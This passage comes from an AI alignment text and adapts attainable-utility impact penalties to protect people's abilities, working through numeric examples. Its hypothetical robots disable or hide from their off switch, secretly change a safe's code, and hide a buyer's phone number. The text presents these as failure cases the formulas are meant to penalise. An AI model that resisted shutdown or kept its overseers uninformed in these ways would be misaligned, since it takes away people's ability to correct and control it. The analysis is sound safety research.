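Distance also makes an agent's abilities differ from other people's. Turner and colleagues note that an agent's abilities may not reflect its effects on distant parts of the world. Suppose a robot turns off the heating in a holiday home by remote control, and the pipes burst. Before they burst, a task that needs a dry kitchen was worth only about 0.005 to the robot, if it was 50 steps from the house, but 0.9 to someone standing at the kitchen door.

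The future-task reward can be adapted to measure other people's abilities directly:

r_aux(s, s′) = β · D(s) · Σⱼ wⱼ · Σᵢ Fⱼ(i) · min(Vⱼᵢ(s), Vⱼᵢ(s′))

Vⱼᵢ is person j's value for task i, Fⱼ(i) is the probability that this person will want to do it, and wⱼ is the person's weight. As before, s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had stood idle. Empathic deep Q-learning is a precedent for protecting someone else's abilities. Turner and colleagues describe it as preserving value for another agent in the environment. AUP, by contrast, doesn't model other agents.

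With this version, the robot loses reward for locking the study, and it can't avoid the loss by having a helper fit the lock. It also behaves better around the off switch if one of the owner's possible tasks is to have the robot off. Suppose switching it off takes the owner one step, so the task is worth 0.9. A robot that disables the switch reduces that value to 0. If the owner would have switched the idle copy off at six, the task is complete in the idle world and worth 1, and a robot that hides for twenty steps reduces the value to 0.12. A robot that lets her switch it off loses nothing on this task, and only a little on tasks for which she would have to switch it on again.

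The size of the penalty depends on the weight of this one task, however. If goals are drawn uniformly from a set of 10,000, the penalty for disabling the switch would be less than 0.0001β. The designer would have to give the off switch its own, much larger weight, based on a judgement about what people need that the formula does not supply.

The value Vⱼᵢ is also hard to define for a person. An optimal policy takes the best action in each state, as if the person knew exactly how the environment worked. If the robot changes the code on a safe without telling the owner, an optimal policy still enters the new code and opens the safe in a few steps, while the real owner has to guess among 10,000 codes. The measure therefore needs a model of what people know and how they act, or it will miss any harm from keeping them uninformed.

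If an action affects several people, the designer also has to combine their losses. Naiff and Goel suggest using the largest individual impact, so an action counts as high-impact if it is high-impact for any one person. Suppose one neighbour loses 0.5 and nine others lose nothing. The average loss is 0.05, but the largest is 0.5. Naiff and Goel think this should be easier than combining everyone's values, because people agree more about what has a large impact than about what is good. The rule is cautious, but it could stop an agent from doing useful work that one person would notice.

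Because the formula still takes a minimum, the agent earns nothing for making people more capable than they would have been by default. A designer could instead reward increases in human power, which would give the agent a reason to hand out keys, tools and information rather than collect them. But without the comparison to an idle world, the agent would again have a reason to interfere with people's choices. An owner who sells her piano gives up every future task that needs it, so an agent rewarded for her power might hide the buyer's telephone number to prevent the sale.

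Such a reward also depends on how the designer adds up power. If one person has power 0.9 and another 0.1, a simple sum counts an extra 0.1 equally for either. Adding the square roots instead makes it worth about 0.13 for the weaker person and 0.05 for the stronger one, so the agent would help the weaker person first. Neither version detects persuasion, because someone the agent has talked into serving its goals can still do everything she could before, so her measured power is unchanged.
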